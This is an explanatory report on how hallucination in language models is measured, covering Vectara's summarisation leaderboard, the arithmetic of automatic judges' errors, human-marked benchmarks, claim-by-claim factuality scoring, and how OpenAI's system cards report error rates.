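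One source was a single sentence that identified Veeru Devgan as a Bollywood stunt choreographer and film director. PaLM-Chat's summary added that he was the father of the actor Ajay Devgn, which is true. It also said that he was the father of Anil Devgan, who is his brother, and that he directed the film *Zakhm*, which Mahesh Bhatt directed. All three additions are unfaithful because the source doesn't contain them, but only the last two are factual errors. Another source said that the actor Mark Wahlberg was a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, and a model's summary said that Pacquiao was a fan of Wahlberg.

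Vectara later replaced the first version of HHEM with a newer one, and the original models' rates changed considerably. The table compares the 2023 results with those on Vectara's public *hallucination-leaderboard* page as of August 2025.

| Model | November 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
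| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

The summaries appear to be the same on both dates, because each model's average summary length and answer rate did not change. The set of documents may have changed slightly, since the calculation used only documents that every model had summarised (831 of the 1,000 by August 2025). Most of the change therefore seems to come from the judge. Claude 2's rate was less than three times GPT-4's under the old judge and nearly ten times GPT-4's under the new one.

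By August 2025, the error rates of the leading models were too close to separate them. The best model had a rate of 0.6% and the fourteenth had 1.4%, which on 831 documents means about 5 summaries with errors for the best and 12 for the fourteenth.

GPT-5's rate of 1.4% was for its high reasoning setting. At the minimal setting, its rate was 4.9%, which would have placed it much lower in the table. But more reasoning didn't always reduce the rate. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 6.8% at its low setting, 4.6% at its default and 5.1% at its high setting.

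### Longer and more difficult documents

Vectara introduced the new leaderboard partly because the old one could no longer distinguish between the best models. The new one uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance, sport and technology. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 words.

Most of the well-known models did much worse than before:

| Model | Old leaderboard, August 2025 | New leaderboard, late 2025 |
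|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high) or 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest error rate on the new leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was also above 10%.

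The old rates were a poor guide to the new ones, even though the task was still summarisation. GPT-5's rate at least doubled while Flash-Lite's rose by less than half a point, so no single correction would convert the old rates into the new ones. The ranking also changed, as GPT-5 at its high setting and gpt-oss-120b were both ahead of Flash-Lite in August but not in the new results.

Vectara had also rewritten the prompt and probably moved to a newer version of HHEM, so the documents aren't the only possible cause. Comparisons within the new leaderboard are more informative, because the prompt and the judge stay the same. Vectara classed 3,792 of the articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. One of the simple texts is a news article about coping with panic attacks, and one of the complex ones is a technical manual's explanation of how the voltages on a chip's pins determine how it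 starts up. Models consistently had higher hallucination rates on the complex articles. Rates also tended to rise with article length, and the differences between subjects were fairly consistent across models.

A model's overall rate therefore depends on the mix of documents. If it hallucinates in 4% of summaries of simple texts and 12% of summaries of complex ones, its rate on an even mix like Vectara's is about 8%. An engineering firm that uses it only for technical manuals should expect a rate closer to 12%.

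Part of the rise with length may come from the scoring method. The prompt allows a summary of up to a fifth of the source's length, so a longer article can produce a longer summary with more claims, any of which could cause the summary to fail. A model could make the same number of errors per claim on long and short articles and still have a higher rate of failed summaries on the long ones.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

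All these rates count the summaries that the judge flagged, which aren't necessarily the bad ones. Suppose 2% of a model's summaries contain an unfaithful statement. The judge catches 80% of the bad summaries but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 summaries:

- 20 are bad, and the judge flags 16 of them.
- 980 are good, and the judge flags 49 of them.

The judge flags 65 summaries, so the reported rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Only about a quarter of the flagged summaries are bad. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are far more good summaries than bad ones.

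The same judge can also report a rate that is too low. If *r* is the true rate, *c* the share of bad summaries that it catches and *f* the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = *c* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

With *c* at 80% and *f* at 5%, this gives:

| True rate | Bad summaries flagged | Good summaries flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
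| 2% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 32.0% | 3.0% | 35.0% |

This judge overstates error rates below 20% and understates those above it, so it makes models look more alike than they are. A model with a true rate of 4% makes twice as many bad summaries as one with a rate of 2%, but its reported rate is less than a quarter higher.

A tester who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can work backwards:

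*r* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

For a reported rate of 6.5%, that is 1.5 ÷ 75, or 2%. But a small change in *f* changes the answer a lot. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of good summaries instead of 5%, the true rate is 3.3%, and if it flags 6%, the true rate is 0.7%. The tester would need to measure *f* very precisely, on documents like those in the test.

If a model's published error rate is very low, say 0.7%, the judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.7% of the model's good summaries. The main risk is then that the judge missed bad ones.

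### How often HHEM is right

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, compared HHEM and other automatic judges with human verdicts on four sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a judge catches and the share of good summaries it passes. Random guessing would score about 50%, and so would passing every summary.

The table gives their results for the open, downloadable version of HHEM and for GPT-4o prompted to reason before answering.

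| Human-marked set | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (summaries by models older than ChatGPT) | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| RAGTruth (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral) | 64.4% | 85.1% |
| TofuEval (summaries of meetings) | 69.4% | 81.6% |
| FaithBench (ten models from 2024 or earlier) | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| Average | 65.8% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o had the highest average of any judge and prompt in this comparison. HHEM did best on the oldest type of summary. It scored low on RAGTruth, even though Vectara had used that collection's training examples to develop it. The FaithBench result exaggerates HHEM's weakness, because the researchers looked for articles on which HHEM and several other judges disagreed.

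Splitting each summary into claims and checking them one at a time raised HHEM's score on FaithBench to 66.7% but lowered its score on TofuEval to 60.9%, and the average barely changed.

These figures may not apply to the leaderboard itself, because Vectara also has a commercial version of HHEM. Vectara's descriptions of the older leaderboard conflict. Tamber and colleagues write that it used the open version, while Vectara's project page names the commercial one. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares the two versions, states that the leaderboard uses the commercial HHEM-2.3.

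On RAGTruth's summaries, the commercial version flagged at least 76% of the hallucinated ones in every group of documents, while the open version never flagged more than 38%. The open version gave the typical hallucinated summary a score of at least 0.64, well above the 0.5 needed to pass. If a judge flagged only 38% of hallucinated summaries and raised no false alarms, it would report a rate of 1.4% when the true rate was 3.7%.

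Vectara has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it sells the better version. Even so, the results show that HHEM-2.3 misses a substantial share of hallucinations. They also show that its accuracy can depend on the length of the source:

| Set and length of source | Balanced accuracy, open version | Balanced accuracy, HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| TofuEval interviews, under 4,608 characters | 71.6% | 78.5% |
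| TofuEval interviews, longer | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| TofuEval meetings, under 4,608 characters | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| TofuEval meetings, longer | 78.6% | 86.0% |

For the meetings, HHEM-2.3 caught 59% of hallucinated summaries when the source was short and 73% when it was long. If it behaves the same way on the leaderboard, reported rates will rise with article length even when the models do equally well on long and short articles. With a true rate of 10% and no false alarms, the reported rate would rise from 5.9% to 7.3%. For the interviews, HHEM-2.3's overall accuracy did not improve with length, so it is unclear how much this effect contributes to the leaderboard's trend. The comparison also divides short sources from long ones at 4,608 characters, only about 1,000 tokens, and has no separate result for documents near 32,000 tokens.

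### Borderline cases

HHEM and human markers disagree partly because some summaries are hard even for people to classify. FaithBench, which labels "benign" and "questionable" passages separately, shows how common such summaries are.

Bao and colleagues had eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark the summaries. At least two people marked each summary, first independently and then after discussing their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Even experienced markers missed hallucinations that others had found.

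Discussion raised agreement considerably, though the researchers encouraged people to keep verdicts they were confident in. Final agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly faithful or clearly bad, 0.68 when benign cases counted as faithful, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category.

A judge that gives only two verdicts must choose one even for borderline summaries. In one of the 2023 examples, the source described plants that police had found in "an elaborate grow house", and PaLM's summary called them cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. The £100,000 figure was made up. Most readers would accept that the plants were cannabis, although the article never named them. If the summary had left out the value, some markers would have failed it and others would have passed it.

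Vectara's prompt now includes an instruction not to make inferences, which gives the judge a reason to fail a summary that contains one. So the leaderboard's rate partly measures how strictly a model follows that instruction.

### Showing the judge human verdicts

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve automatic judging with a method called FaithJudge. The judge is a general language model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Before it assesses a summary, it receives other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have already marked and labelled the unfaithful passages. These examples show which mistakes models tend to make with that article and what people counted as unfaithful.

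FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the researchers could test the method by giving the judge nine labelled summaries and asking it about the tenth. On clear cases, the judge's balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% at best for the same model without the examples. More examples mainly helped it catch more bad summaries, and only slightly increased false alarms.

Its verdicts on all 750 summaries were:

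| Human label | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| Faithful | 27 | 176 |

The judge caught 81% of the clearly bad summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful ones. Among these clear cases, the hallucination rate based on its labels would be 58%, compared with 66% based on human labels. The judge's rate was too low because bad summaries were so common in this set that its misses outnumbered its false alarms. Ordinary summaries contain far fewer errors, so the same false-alarm rate would tend to make the judge's rate too high.

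FaithJudge's ranking of models was also closer to the human ranking. With all three kinds of hallucination included, FaithJudge put 6 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models in the opposite order from the human markers, while the HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. In 2024, Bao and colleagues found that the leaderboard's ranking generally matched the human one. The later comparison, which is less favourable to HHEM, used a larger version of FaithBench and combined the markers' labels differently.

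FaithJudge's main weakness is that it needs human-marked summaries of every article in the test. Marking several summaries of each of Vectara's 7,700 articles would be an enormous job, especially for the longest ones. The human labels also contain some mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge, and these will tend to carry over into the judge's verdicts.

The method gives much higher rates than the old leaderboard. The table shows results for five models. The FaithBench articles come from the old leaderboard's documents.

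| Model | Old leaderboard, marked by HHEM | RAGTruth articles, marked by FaithJudge | FaithBench articles, marked by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 7% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 10% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 15% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 13% | 44% |

GPT-4o's rate is 1.5% in one column and 40% in another, although it was summarising short texts in both. Much of the difference comes from how the articles were selected. The FaithBench articles were those on which the automatic judges had disagreed, and for RAGTruth the researchers left out every article on which no model had hallucinated. The change of judge and the rule that an unusable reply counts as a hallucination also matter. The order of the models is more stable than the rates. The two Gemini models have the lowest rates in every column, but Claude and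 GPT-4o swap places on FaithBench, as do Claude and Llama on RAGTruth.

### Using several judges

A model that acts as a judge may favour its own writing. FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's FACTS Leaderboard that tests replies based on long documents, uses judges from different companies to reduce this bias. Its original version combined the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

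Tamber and colleagues looked for the same bias by having three models use the FaithJudge method to judge each other's replies and their own. Each model supplied 511 replies, mostly summaries and answers to questions about a supplied text. The table shows how many replies each judge counted as hallucinated.

| Model that wrote the replies | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
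|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

None of the three judges ranked its own model higher than both of the others did, and Gemini ranked itself narrowly behind o3-mini. The choice of judge had a much larger effect on the rates. For the same replies, o3-mini's rate was 6% when Gemini judged them and 18% when Llama did.

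Combining judges sometimes helps. It can cancel out their individual biases, but not the mistakes that most of them share. On RAGTruth's summaries, a majority vote of these three models had a balanced accuracy of 88%, compared with 85% for o3-mini alone. On FaithBench's clear cases, however, a vote that combined o3-mini with three weaker judges reached 80%, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The 31% of replies that did not earn credit is more than twice the model's 13.6% hallucination rate on Vectara's new leaderboard. The two tests use different requests, documents and judges, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

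### News, medicine and law

In an early study with human experts, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) found that models made fewer mistakes when summarising specialised documents than when summarising news. Their paper, *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, tested GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, on 50 texts each from news, medical research and US legislation. Linguists checked the news summaries, doctors checked the medical ones and lawyers checked the legal ones. Two experts in each field marked every sentence that was inconsistent with the source.

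Both models had a higher share of inconsistent sentences in news than in medicine or law. In news, they more often added information that wasn't in the article, while in medicine and law they more typically misstated information that was in the source.

Ramprasad and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models copied more of the original wording from medical papers, which leaves less room for made-up details. They also seemed to contain more information about the news. When given only a title and asked for an overview of the topic, they produced text that overlapped more with the real article for news than for the other two fields. A model that already contains information about a story may add some of it to the summary. If so, the information that helps a model answer closed-book questions could make its summaries less faithful. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that needs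 more testing.

The prompt may also have contributed because, unlike Vectara's, it didn't tell the models to use only the article. The study covers just two models, both now old, and only texts shorter than 4,096 tokens. Its results show that a specialised subject doesn't always mean a higher rate. They don't contradict Vectara's finding that complex articles cause more hallucinations, because a medical paper and a chip manual are difficult in different ways.

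Automatic judges were less reliable outside news. The researchers compared four of them with the experts, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.59 for news, 0.15 to 0.30 for legislation, and −0.03 to 0.11 for medicine. The medical figures are hard to interpret because the summaries contained so few errors. These judges are older than the ones on current leaderboards, but the result is a reason to check a judge separately in each field. A judge that catches a smaller share of the errors in legal summaries than in news summaries will make the legal ones look more faithful than they are.

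### What a faithful summary can get wrong

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still write poor summaries, because HHEM checks whether the article supports what is in the summary but not whether the summary leaves out anything important. Suppose an article reports that a new drug relieved pain but doubled the risk of a stroke. A summary that mentions only the pain relief is dangerously misleading, even though the article supports every statement in it.

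Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by copying out part of the article. They treat usefulness as a separate question from faithfulness. The leaderboard's average summary length is a rough way to spot very short replies, though these don't always have fewer hallucinations. In August 2025, Google's small Flan-T5-large model averaged only 21 words per summary and still had a hallucination rate of 18%.

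A summary that repeats its source's mistakes still counts as faithful, which is appropriate because the reader wants to know what the document contains. But this makes the measured error rate a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misinforms people when it draws on web pages, since some of those pages will be false or out of date.

Finally, the test supplies every fact the model needs, so the model never has to recall a fact, recognise that it has forgotten one or decide whether to guess. In 2023, Vectara argued that the results could be used to estimate the accuracy of search-based chatbots "when provided with accurate search results". That is reasonable for documents similar to those in the test. On the project's page, Vectara went further and called summarisation a "good analogue" for how truthful models are overall, a description it still used in August 2025. Summaries alone can't support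 that claim, because a model could restate every document perfectly and still invent an answer when it has no document to read.

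## Long answers checked claim by claim, in tests and in real use

People often ask chatbots for explanations, biographies or advice that run to several paragraphs. These replies have no single reference answer, and those written from memory have no source document to compare them with. Testers therefore break each reply into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time, and look for evidence about each claim.

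### One reply, taken apart

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marie Curie, and it replies: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. She shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel, and won the chemistry prize in 1910. She usually ate lunch in her laboratory. Her life is an inspiration."

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. One model splits each sentence into claims, a search tool looks for evidence in a source such as Wikipedia or the web, and another model labels each claim "supported" or "not supported". The last sentence of the Curie reply is an opinion, so the tester drops it. That leaves seven claims:

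| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Agrees | Supported |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Agrees | Supported |
| Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize | Agrees | Supported |
| Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie | Agrees | Supported |
| Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Henri Becquerel | Agrees | Supported |
| Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 | She won it in 1911 | Not supported |
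| Curie usually ate lunch in her laboratory | The search finds nothing | Not supported |

The reply's *precision* is the share of its claims that have support, here 5 of 7, or 71%. The error rate per claim is the remaining 29%.

The evidence contradicts only one of the seven claims, so a tester who counts only contradicted claims as errors would report an error rate of 14%. The same reply can also get a different precision score depending on how the first model breaks it into claims. If the model splits the chemistry claim into two ("Curie won the chemistry prize" and "she won it in 1910"), precision rises to 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. If it fails to drop the opinion and the search finds no support for it, precision falls to 5 ÷ 8, or 63%.

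### From biographies to other subjects

The method became popular with *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They asked models for biographies of people who had Wikipedia pages and checked every claim against Wikipedia. Human markers found support for only 58% of the claims made by the ChatGPT of that time. A smaller share of claims was supported for more obscure people, and claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones.

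Biographies suit this method because they consist mostly of checkable facts, many of which are covered by a single Wikipedia page. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that FActScore's way of extracting claims works only for biographies.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extended the method. Its test, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, all written by GPT-4. Its automatic checker, SAFE, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". It then discards claims that are irrelevant to the question and runs several Google searches for each remaining claim.

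SAFE agreed with human markers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. That is a good result for an automatic checker, but it implies that SAFE mislabelled at least 7% of all claims (24% of the 28% where it disagreed with people). As with summaries, a checker that makes this many mistakes can't measure a low error rate precisely.

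FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as something a search could settle, a weakness that Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VeriScore* (2024) addresses by extracting only verifiable claims. VeriScore also uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what each claim means. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Song and colleagues also argue that a relevance check removes many verifiable claims. For example, a false remark about Becquerel in a reply about Curie might go unchecked, even though it would still mislead the reader.

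### How testers check claims now

Checking is slow and expensive when every claim needs its own searches. At three searches per claim, a reply with 50 claims takes 150 searches, and a test may include thousands of replies. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of several newer methods that reduce this work. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass, given the evidence. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the checker's confidence is already high. It also uses longer parts of the documents found, since the short snippets on a results page often lack the relevant detail.

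The checker in *EAVer* (2026) rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low, and groups the claims by the person or thing they concern. It searches only if a group contains a claim rated medium or low. All seven claims about Curie could share one search. But if the checker rated its confidence in every claim in the group as high, including the wrong date for the chemistry prize, it would approve the date without looking it up. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so skipping the search could miss errors that chatbots have in common.

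Testers also have to decide what counts as a claim. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to use the user's question as context without extracting claims from it, and to keep any "not" inside the main statement. Otherwise "Curie did not patent her process" might become "Curie patented her process", and the checker would mark a true sentence as false.

TriQua also leaves out pure advice, such as "You should verify this". This is reasonable for a test of facts, because advice isn't true or false in the same way. But advice may be the most harmful part of a medical or legal reply. A chatbot could describe a drug accurately, recommend it to someone who shouldn't take it, and still score 100% on precision.

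The method has no standard version. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that researchers who try to make models more factual don't test their techniques with a common setup, common benchmarks and a reliable metric. Rates from two papers may therefore differ because of the splitting rules, the search tool or the checker, even if both used the same prompts.

AI companies use the method as well. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI took prompts from LongFact and FActScore and used its o3 model as the checker. o3 listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, looked them up on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The thinking version of GPT-5 made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on these prompts, whether or not the models could browse the web while answering. On typical ChatGPT prompts, checked with a different procedure,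 o3's error rate per claim was only 2.8 times as high as GPT-5's (12.7% against 4.5%). Results on the public prompts put the two models in the right order but would have been a poor guide to how much more accurate ChatGPT became for its users.

### Why short replies score well

A chatbot can get perfect precision by making very few claims. If it had answered the question about Curie with "She was born in Warsaw", its precision would have been 100%, compared with 71% for the fuller reply. A model trained only to raise precision might leave out any claim with even a slight chance of being wrong.

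The LongFact researchers responded by adding a *recall* term, which gives credit for the number of supported claims up to a target, *K*. Their combined score, called F1@K, is:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
- Recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, or 1 if there are more than *K*
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The choice of *K* determines how long the ideal reply is:

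| Reply | Precision | F1 at *K* = 5 | F1 at *K* = 20 | F1 at *K* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 supported claims, 0 unsupported | 100% | 100% | 40% | 22% |
| 18 supported claims, 2 unsupported | 90% | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 40 supported claims, 10 unsupported | 80% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The short reply scores highest when the target is 5 claims, the medium one when it is 20, and the long one when it is 40. The LongFact researchers reported results for targets of 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of claims in the replies they collected. Song and colleagues set the target, *K*, separately for each kind of task, since a good biography contains more facts than a good answer to a simple question.

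This recall term measures only quantity. It gives the same credit for Curie's birthplace as for her second Nobel Prize, and it doesn't penalise a reply that leaves out the fact the user needed. A fuller measure would require someone to list, for every question, the facts that a reply ought to contain.

Another solution is to publish the number of correct claims alongside the error rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. On typical ChatGPT prompts, the thinking model averaged 7.2 correct claims per reply, compared with 7.7 for o3. Its error rate per claim was about a third of o3's, so shorter replies can explain only a small part of the improvement.

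### From wrong claims to wrong replies

A low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per reply. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a reply with 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

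| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

For 95% of 20-claim replies to be free of errors, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.26%.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same replies, so fewer replies contain an error than if errors were independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, the career and the date of death wrong in one reply. Models are also much more accurate on some subjects than others, as the lower precision for obscure people in FActScore shows.

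Imagine 100 replies with 20 claims each. At an error rate of 2%, 40 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. How many replies contain an error depends on how those 40 are spread:

| How the 40 errors are spread | Replies with an error |
|---|---|
| One per reply | 40 |
| At random | about 33 |
| In groups of four | 10 |
| Two replies in which every claim is wrong | 2 |

If every reply makes *n* claims and a share *p* of all claims is wrong, the share of replies with an error must lie between *p* and *n* × *p*, or between 2% and 40% here. The error rate per claim doesn't determine where in that range the share falls.

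Differences in error rates between subjects are enough to make errors cluster in some replies, even if the errors within each reply are independent. Suppose 90% of replies are about familiar subjects, where 0.5% of claims are wrong, and 10% are about obscure ones, where 15.5% are wrong. The average is still 2%. About 10% of replies on familiar subjects and 97% of those on obscure subjects contain at least one error, so the overall share is 18% instead of 33%.

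Error rates also vary with the kind of claim. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used FActScore to look for patterns in models' errors and found relatively high rates for numbers and dates. A reply full of statistics therefore has a higher risk of error than average, even on a subject the model usually handles well.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5 show how much the formula can overstate the problem. The company's chart gives the error rate per claim and the average number of correct claims per reply, which together give the average number of wrong claims. The fourth column applies the formula to those averages.

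| Model | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply | Replies with any error, if errors were independent | Replies with a major error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 7.2 | 0.3 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 main | 5.9 | 0.6 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 1.0 | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 70% | 22.0% |

The last two columns are far apart partly because the reported figures leave out replies with only minor errors. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to errors clustering in the same replies and to differences in length, since very long replies can contain many of the errors. OpenAI didn't publish the share of replies with any error, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributes. For the thinking model, the share with any error could be anywhere from 4.8% to about 34%.

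### Questions from real users

A language model wrote LongFact's prompts, and FActScore's prompts all ask for biographies. Neither set resembles the mix of homework, health worries, shopping and office work that people bring to chatbots. Companies that run chatbots can test them on real conversations instead. OpenAI has published several such results, beginning with GPT-5's in August 2025. In that test, both the models and the automatic judge could browse the web.

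OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) repeated this kind of test for GPT-5.2. It described the new thinking model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also used a model to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of the thinking model's claims were wrong in each area.

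The card gives its overall results as charts. The website Aigazine published figures for them, shown here below OpenAI's earlier result for GPT-5:

| Model and date of the card | Claims with an error | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
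| GPT-5.2 thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If Aigazine's figures are right, GPT-5's error rate per claim fell by three quarters between the two cards, while its error rate per reply rose by half. OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime, but that would normally move both rates in the same direction, so a change in the test is more likely. In August, GPT-5 made about 7.5 claims per reply. With that many claims, December's 1.1% error rate would mean about 0.08 wrong claims per reply, so at most 8% of replies could contain an error. For 7.3% of replies to contain a major error, almost every error would have to be major and the only one in its reply. The December test therefore probably extracted more claims from each reply, which would lower the rate per claim even if the replies were no more accurate.

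Errors fell by 27% counted by claim and 21% counted by reply from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, according to the December figures for both models. Comparing 4.5% for GPT-5 with 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would instead suggest a fall of more than 80%.

The error rate of under 1% in five areas is also per claim, so it has to be converted to give the share of replies with an error. If a legal answer contains 30 claims, each with a 0.9% chance of being wrong, the formula gives a 24% chance of at least one error. That chance would be lower if errors cluster in the same answers, but the share of flawed answers could still be many times higher than 1%.

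OpenAI published relative improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. A 52.5% drop could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, which would have very different consequences for someone asking about a drug dose.

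### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI changed the test in its system card again with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The hallucination section now covers only conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counts replies with any error and also measures how often the new model repeats the error that the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Its advantage was largest at very low reasoning settings, where the model has little time to catch a mistake before replying.

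OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, also has a section on cases flagged by users. Tests on these cases help show whether OpenAI has fixed known problems but, as OpenAI warns, they can't replace the earlier tests as an estimate of everyday accuracy. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 replies contain an error, and users flag 1% of the wrong replies and 0.01% of the correct ones. They would flag 50 wrong replies and about 10 correct ones, so over 80% of the flagged replies would contain an error, compared with 5% of all replies.

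Flagged samples also over-represent errors that people notice. A user will spot a wrong date in a summary of their own career, but may never discover that the chatbot misstated a tax rule. The samples largely miss the errors that users don't recognise, which are the most likely to mislead them.

The comparison between models may be skewed as well. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. If the tester collects only prompts that the first model got wrong, the second will look far more accurate, although their error rates are equal. OpenAI took its conversations from users of earlier models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those models, part of Astra's lead comes from how OpenAI chose the conversations.

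### How much weight the company figures can bear

The main strength of OpenAI's tests on typical prompts is that they include common requests in roughly their real proportions, while a test such as SimpleQA is made up of questions that models find hard. For the average ChatGPT user, 4.5% of claims was therefore a better estimate of GPT-5's error rate than 40% on SimpleQA. The 4.5% figure applied to ChatGPT with browsing on in August 2025, averaged over everything people asked.

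But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the conversations are private and the company has good reason not to publish them. Its GPT-5 card doesn't give the number of prompts or explain how OpenAI decided that they were representative. If the sample includes many requests to reword an email, which give the model few facts to get wrong, the error rate per reply will be lower than it is for people who ask factual questions.

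Automatic marking adds more uncertainty, particularly when the chatbot and the judge both search the web. If both find the same inaccurate page, the chatbot may repeat the page's mistake and the judge may mark it correct. Qiu and colleagues tested how well fourteen models could spot errors that other models had planted in factual texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 84% of the time, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would score about 50%. A judge that can search should do better than that on ordinary replies, though Qiu and colleagues found that web search only partly solved the problem.

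OpenAI also chooses which results to publish and in what form. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it first reported error rates on typical prompts, then relative improvements, and then results from flagged conversations, so readers can't follow one measure from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should explain what has changed in a test whenever they revise a published score. Such an explanation would also help when a company replaces one test with another.

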